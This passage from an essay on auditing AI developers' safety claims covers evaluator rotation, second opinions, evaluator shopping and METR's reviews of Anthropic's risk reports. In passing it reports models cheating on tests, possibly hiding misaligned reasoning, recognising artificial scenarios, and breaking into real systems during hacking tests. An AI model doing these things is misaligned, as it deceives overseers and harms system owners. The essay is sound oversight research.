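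A common compromise in finance is to change the lead and keep the firm. An AI evaluator with a team of four could bring in a new lead from outside the team after every four quarterly assessments. The other three members could serve 12 assessments each, with one replaced every four assessments. If these replacements fell halfway between the changes of lead, no assessment would start with more than one new person, and nobody would stay longer than three years.

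The American results suggest that this would do little harm but might not help much either. A new lead who shadows the old one for months may already agree with her by the time he takes over. The team could give him the technical notes straight away but hold back its past conclusions until he has drafted his own assessment plan. He would lose little time and would have to decide for himself what to check.

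Outsiders may accept this compromise. ICAS, the professional body for Scotland's chartered accountants, reviewed the research on firm rotation and found the evidence on audit quality and independence inconclusive, with some evidence that rotation makes auditors look more independent. *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence* describes an experiment in which non-professional investors saw no significant difference in independence between changing the firm every five years and changing only the partner. They considered auditors more independent when the company had a strong audit committee. For an AI developer, a board that defends its evaluators might reassure the public more than changing evaluators would.

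Rotating the person who leads an assessment doesn't change the evaluating organisation's need for future work or access. Addressing that need would require appointing the organisation for a fixed term that neither side can renew, such as 12 quarterly assessments, and having someone other than the developer choose its successor. Small evaluators would struggle even to rotate leads. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and some groups may have only one person who can lead a given kind of test.

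Those groups could at least rotate the people who work inside the developer, since the research on inspectors gives the clearest reason for concern about them. Analysts who only read the records could stay longer and preserve knowledge of the systems. OpenAI's pilots with Transluce (six weeks) and Apollo Research (four months) are too short for rotation to matter yet. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, which both companies expect to invest in for five years, is long enough to need a rotation rule.

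## What second opinions and re-checks add

Rotation replaces an evaluator who may have become too comfortable with a developer. The alternative is to keep that evaluator, who knows the developer's systems, and have someone else check her work. How much this helps depends on what the second person does and who decides whether the public hears about it.

### Four ways to check a result

In a blind repeat test, a second evaluator tests the same model on the same question without knowing what the first one found. This can expose almost any mistake, including a badly designed test, but it costs about as much as the original assessment.

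Reviewing an assessment takes less work than repeating it. The reviewer reads the finished report, and perhaps the evidence behind it, and judges whether the conclusion follows. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood separates generating facts from analysing evidence, and doubts that the same organisation should necessarily do both. He expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that matter, with companies reporting the rest. A reviewer who relies on reported facts can spot a weak argument but will usually miss a wrong measurement.

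In a back-check, someone repeats a sample of the first evaluator's measurements, as the engineers in Gujarat did. Suppose an evaluator reports 50 results and five are wrong. A back-check of ten randomly chosen results has a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. If only one result is wrong, the chance of including it is 20%. Back-checks are therefore better at exposing a careless evaluator than at finding a single crucial mistake.

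Finally, a developer can commission a rival assessment from another evaluator it chooses. This assessment may be just as good as a blind repeat test, but the developer may have asked for it because it disliked the first result, and it may publish only the result it prefers.

### How many faults get through

Suppose each evaluator misses a fault 20% of the time. If two evaluators' misses are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Independence here is statistical: one evaluator's miss doesn't make the other's more likely. Two evaluators with no ties to the developer can still lack it, for example if both use artificial scenarios that the model recognises as tests. With a miss rate of m and a correlation of ρ between the misses,

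chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two evaluators each miss 20% of problems and their misses correlate at 0.5, both will miss the same problem 12% of the time, which is the 4% expected from independent misses plus 8% from the correlation. If their misses correlate perfectly, the figure is 20%, and the second evaluator catches nothing that the first missed.

Evaluator shopping can work even when no evaluator is dishonest or lenient. Suppose a developer commissions three independent evaluators, each with an 80% chance of finding a fault, and publishes only the most favourable report. All three will find the fault 51% of the time (0.8³), so the developer has a 49% chance of getting at least one report that misses it. With ten evaluators, that chance rises to 89%.

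The table is also based on the assumptions that 10% of models have the fault and that evaluators never raise false alarms. Its last column shows the probability that a model has the fault when every report the public sees is clean.

| What the public sees | Chance of missing a fault | Chance that a cleared model is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 20% | 2.2% |
| Two reports, independent misses | 4% | 0.4% |
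| Two reports, misses correlated at 0.5 | 12% | 1.3% |
| All of three independent reports | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| The most favourable of three independent reports | 49% | 5.1% |

The developer in the last row has paid for three times as much testing as the one in the first row, but its clean report provides less than half as much evidence of safety.

Using evaluators with different methods helps the public when every report is published. But if the developer publishes only the report it likes best, different methods make it more likely to have a clean report on a faulty model. If all three evaluators always missed the same faults, this would happen only 20% of the time.

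Extra evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 5% of sound models, two independent evaluators will flag almost 10% between them. A developer who must satisfy both before releasing a model can fairly object to this, and the remedy is to investigate a disagreement before acting on it.

### Second opinions in medicine

Medicine has better data on how often second opinions differ. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) covers 286 patients whom primary-care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic. Mayo doctors confirmed the original diagnosis in 12% of cases, refined it in 66%, and reached a distinctly different one in 21%.

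A misdiagnosis rate of one fifth among referred patients overstates the rate among all primary-care patients, because clinicians refer the cases that puzzle them. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the wrong diagnosis, and clinicians refer 60% of those and 10% of the rest, they refer 30 patients with a wrong diagnosis and 95 with a right one. The error rate is then 24% among referred patients but 5% among all patients. Re-testing only the AI results that somebody already doubts would exaggerate evaluators' error rate in the same way.

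Patients who seek a second opinion themselves are also unusual, since many are dissatisfied or not getting better. *Patient-Initiated Second Opinions*, a systematic review by Payne, Singh and colleagues (2014), found that the second doctor typically confirmed the first. But the share of second opinions that brought a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis ranged from 10% to 62% across studies. That range is too wide for any single figure from medicine to predict how often a second evaluator of an AI model would disagree with the first.

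A changed opinion is also not always better. Suppose the first doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and the second, independently, 85% of the time. They will disagree in 29% of cases, and the first doctor will be right in about two-fifths of those. The second doctor also often has more time and later test results, so a better answer doesn't prove the first doctor was careless.

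The best evidence on blinding comes from breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) reports a comparison in the Netherlands that alternated monthly between blind reading, where the second radiologist didn't know the first one's decision, and informed reading, where they did. The programme detected 83% of cancers with blind reading and 76% with informed reading. Radiologists also sent more women for further tests with blind reading (3.3% against 2.8%), most of whom turned out not to have cancer.

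In both groups, two qualified readers looked at the same images, so the most likely explanation is that some readers who knew a colleague had seen nothing wrong deferred to that colleague. By contrast, in Moore's experiment with auditors, working out their own figures before seeing the company's made no detectable difference. The screening study is much larger and has real outcomes, but reading mammograms is a more uniform task than judging a developer's safeguards.

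### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the longest public series of second opinions in AI. The first opinion in each case is Anthropic's own. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews, two of which cover different sections of the same report.

| Published | Subject | Did METR accept the conclusion? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | The model might hide simple misaligned reasoning |
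| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Yes | Weak tests of alignment; little evidence on the limits of the model's abilities |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Yes, but on other evidence | The report didn't support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Yes, according to Mowshowitz | Methodology |
| November 2026 | Automated research | Yes on risk | Anthropic may already have crossed a warning threshold |

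Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic staff, including Bowman and Wagner, wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company released it with an internal review and one by METR.

That first round produced the clearest example of a reviewer's question changing a developer's answer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One, which a blind tester wouldn't have known to ask about, concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's reasoning traces. A model penalised for what it writes there may learn to leave things out. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found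 that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic agreed and let METR contact people privately, but METR had managed only one interview by publication. METR noticed no substantial inconsistency in that interview, though one employee can't verify much.

Over the two months of work, METR's list of problems shrank from six significant and 17 minor ones to three significant and nine minor. Some problems on the final list were new, so Anthropic's revisions had resolved more of the original ones than the totals suggest. But the final review doesn't show most of METR's original objections.

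In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as Anthropic first sent it and another of Anthropic's revision, with a list of the differences. Anthropic's revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it was "uncertain" about a key claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

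A careful reader can find problems without running any tests, as one of METR's smaller criticisms shows. Anthropic had written that none of 16 staff surveyed believed the model could, within three months, be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR compared this with Anthropic's own system card, which reported that three of the 16 had originally called it likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up might also have put pressure on them.

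METR added evidence from its own time-horizon tests. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't used identical procedures for the two models. It also acknowledged that it would have been less confident that the risk was low if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a reviewer working before release wouldn't have had.

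METR disagreed most sharply in the May review. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and thought the survey provided little evidence about risk anyway. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. Someone told only that METR agreed with the conclusion would not know that it had found Anthropic's argument inadequate.

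The October review was much more limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the outcome as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that risk is low. Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August, as the Japanese trade site ITmedia (2026) reported. It based the change on how its models had behaved in tests, so the change can't be attributed to METR's earlier criticism.

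METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in all five of its reviews. An honest reviewer could have done that, but so could one reluctant to upset the company, so the reviews have been useful so far mainly for the errors they uncovered.

Anthropic could have vetoed at least two of the reviews, those of March and October 2026, but didn't. It let METR say publicly that the March review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared.

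### A threshold that may already have been crossed

METR had far more information for the November review because it was also making its own measurements of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

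The public version of Anthropic's report, released in August, described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public version sounded more confident than the private one, and a reviewer who had only the public version couldn't have known that.

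METR's own measurement doesn't settle the question either. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so a doubling of the earlier rate is well within it. METR added in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to read it.

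Mowshowitz quotes a comment by METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had read the report and Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Within days, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without treating the threshold as crossed. Mowshowitz disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Cotra's second opinion gave outsiders grounds to challenge the decision but did not prevent it.

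### The incident Anthropic missed

Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can expose a mistake before the reviewer sees the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

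Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but finding four known cases is an easy test, because a search that misses 20% of incidents would still find all four 41% of the time. Claude was also checking the conduct of other Claude models, so it may share some of their blind spots. In its comments on how Anthropic screens its training tasks, METR had recommended using several different language models for important reviews.

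### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results simultaneously in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For some tests, the companies relaxed safeguards that normally apply to customers.

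Anthropic reported that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models gave fewer false answers in a test of factual accuracy because they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. It also found them easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

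A competitor has no fee to lose and would benefit from finding faults, which should make it a strict evaluator. Anthropic's praise for o3 is credible for the same reason. But each company knew the other was writing about its models at the same time, which could have made both more polite. Each also used tests it had developed while working on its own models, which may have given those models an advantage. The exercise covered only public models, so it did not check unreleased ones or either company's internal monitoring.

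### One model, two outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have rarely published separate answers to the same question about the same model. The closest example is the US and UK AI Safety Institutes' joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024. Both institutes tested the model's hacking ability, each with its own set of challenges.

The American institute gave Claude 40 public challenges. Claude solved 32.5% of them, and the best comparison model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", Claude solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 29%.

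The two results are compatible, because the gap in the American test was a single challenge and chance could easily have produced either gap. But a developer free to publish only one result could have claimed either that its model was the best at hacking of those tested or that it wasn't. The two results together show that the model was about as good as its strongest rivals. The institutes worked together on the report, so the comparison wasn't blind.

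### What makes a second opinion informative

Someone other than the developer should choose the second evaluator. Even if a developer must publish both reports, it can weaken the check by picking two evaluators who tend to miss the same faults. In the earlier example, this triples the chance that a fault gets through. The reserve in Kalkar's proposed fund would take that choice away from developers, and a developer's board could do so sooner.

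The two evaluators should also use different methods. One of METR's main objections to Anthropic's alignment tests was that a model may recognise artificial scenarios and behave well in them. A second evaluator using new artificial scenarios could easily get the same false reassurance. An evaluator who instead examined records of the model's behaviour in ordinary work inside the company would be more likely to notice the problem.

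Blinding is harder to arrange, since a reviewer can't assess a report without reading it. But she can write down her own view of the evidence before she sees anyone else's. In both the 2025 and March 2026 reviews, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal team's review while METR was still working. This may have saved METR time and pointed it to real problems, but it also made agreement between METR and the internal team weaker evidence than if METR had finished its own review before seeing the draft.

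Publishing every result matters most, because without it the other precautions can make things worse. A public register of access requests would also help if it listed the question each evaluator planned to examine. A developer could still redact a report, but it couldn't withhold one unnoticed. Code names and a delay of a few months would mostly keep unreleased models secret.

Nobody could repeat every assessment this way, because even a single assessment can get too little time and too few people. Repeating a random sample would show how reliable evaluators are in general. The remaining effort should go to results close to a threshold, such as a speed-up of 1.97 against a limit of 2, where a small error would change the decision.
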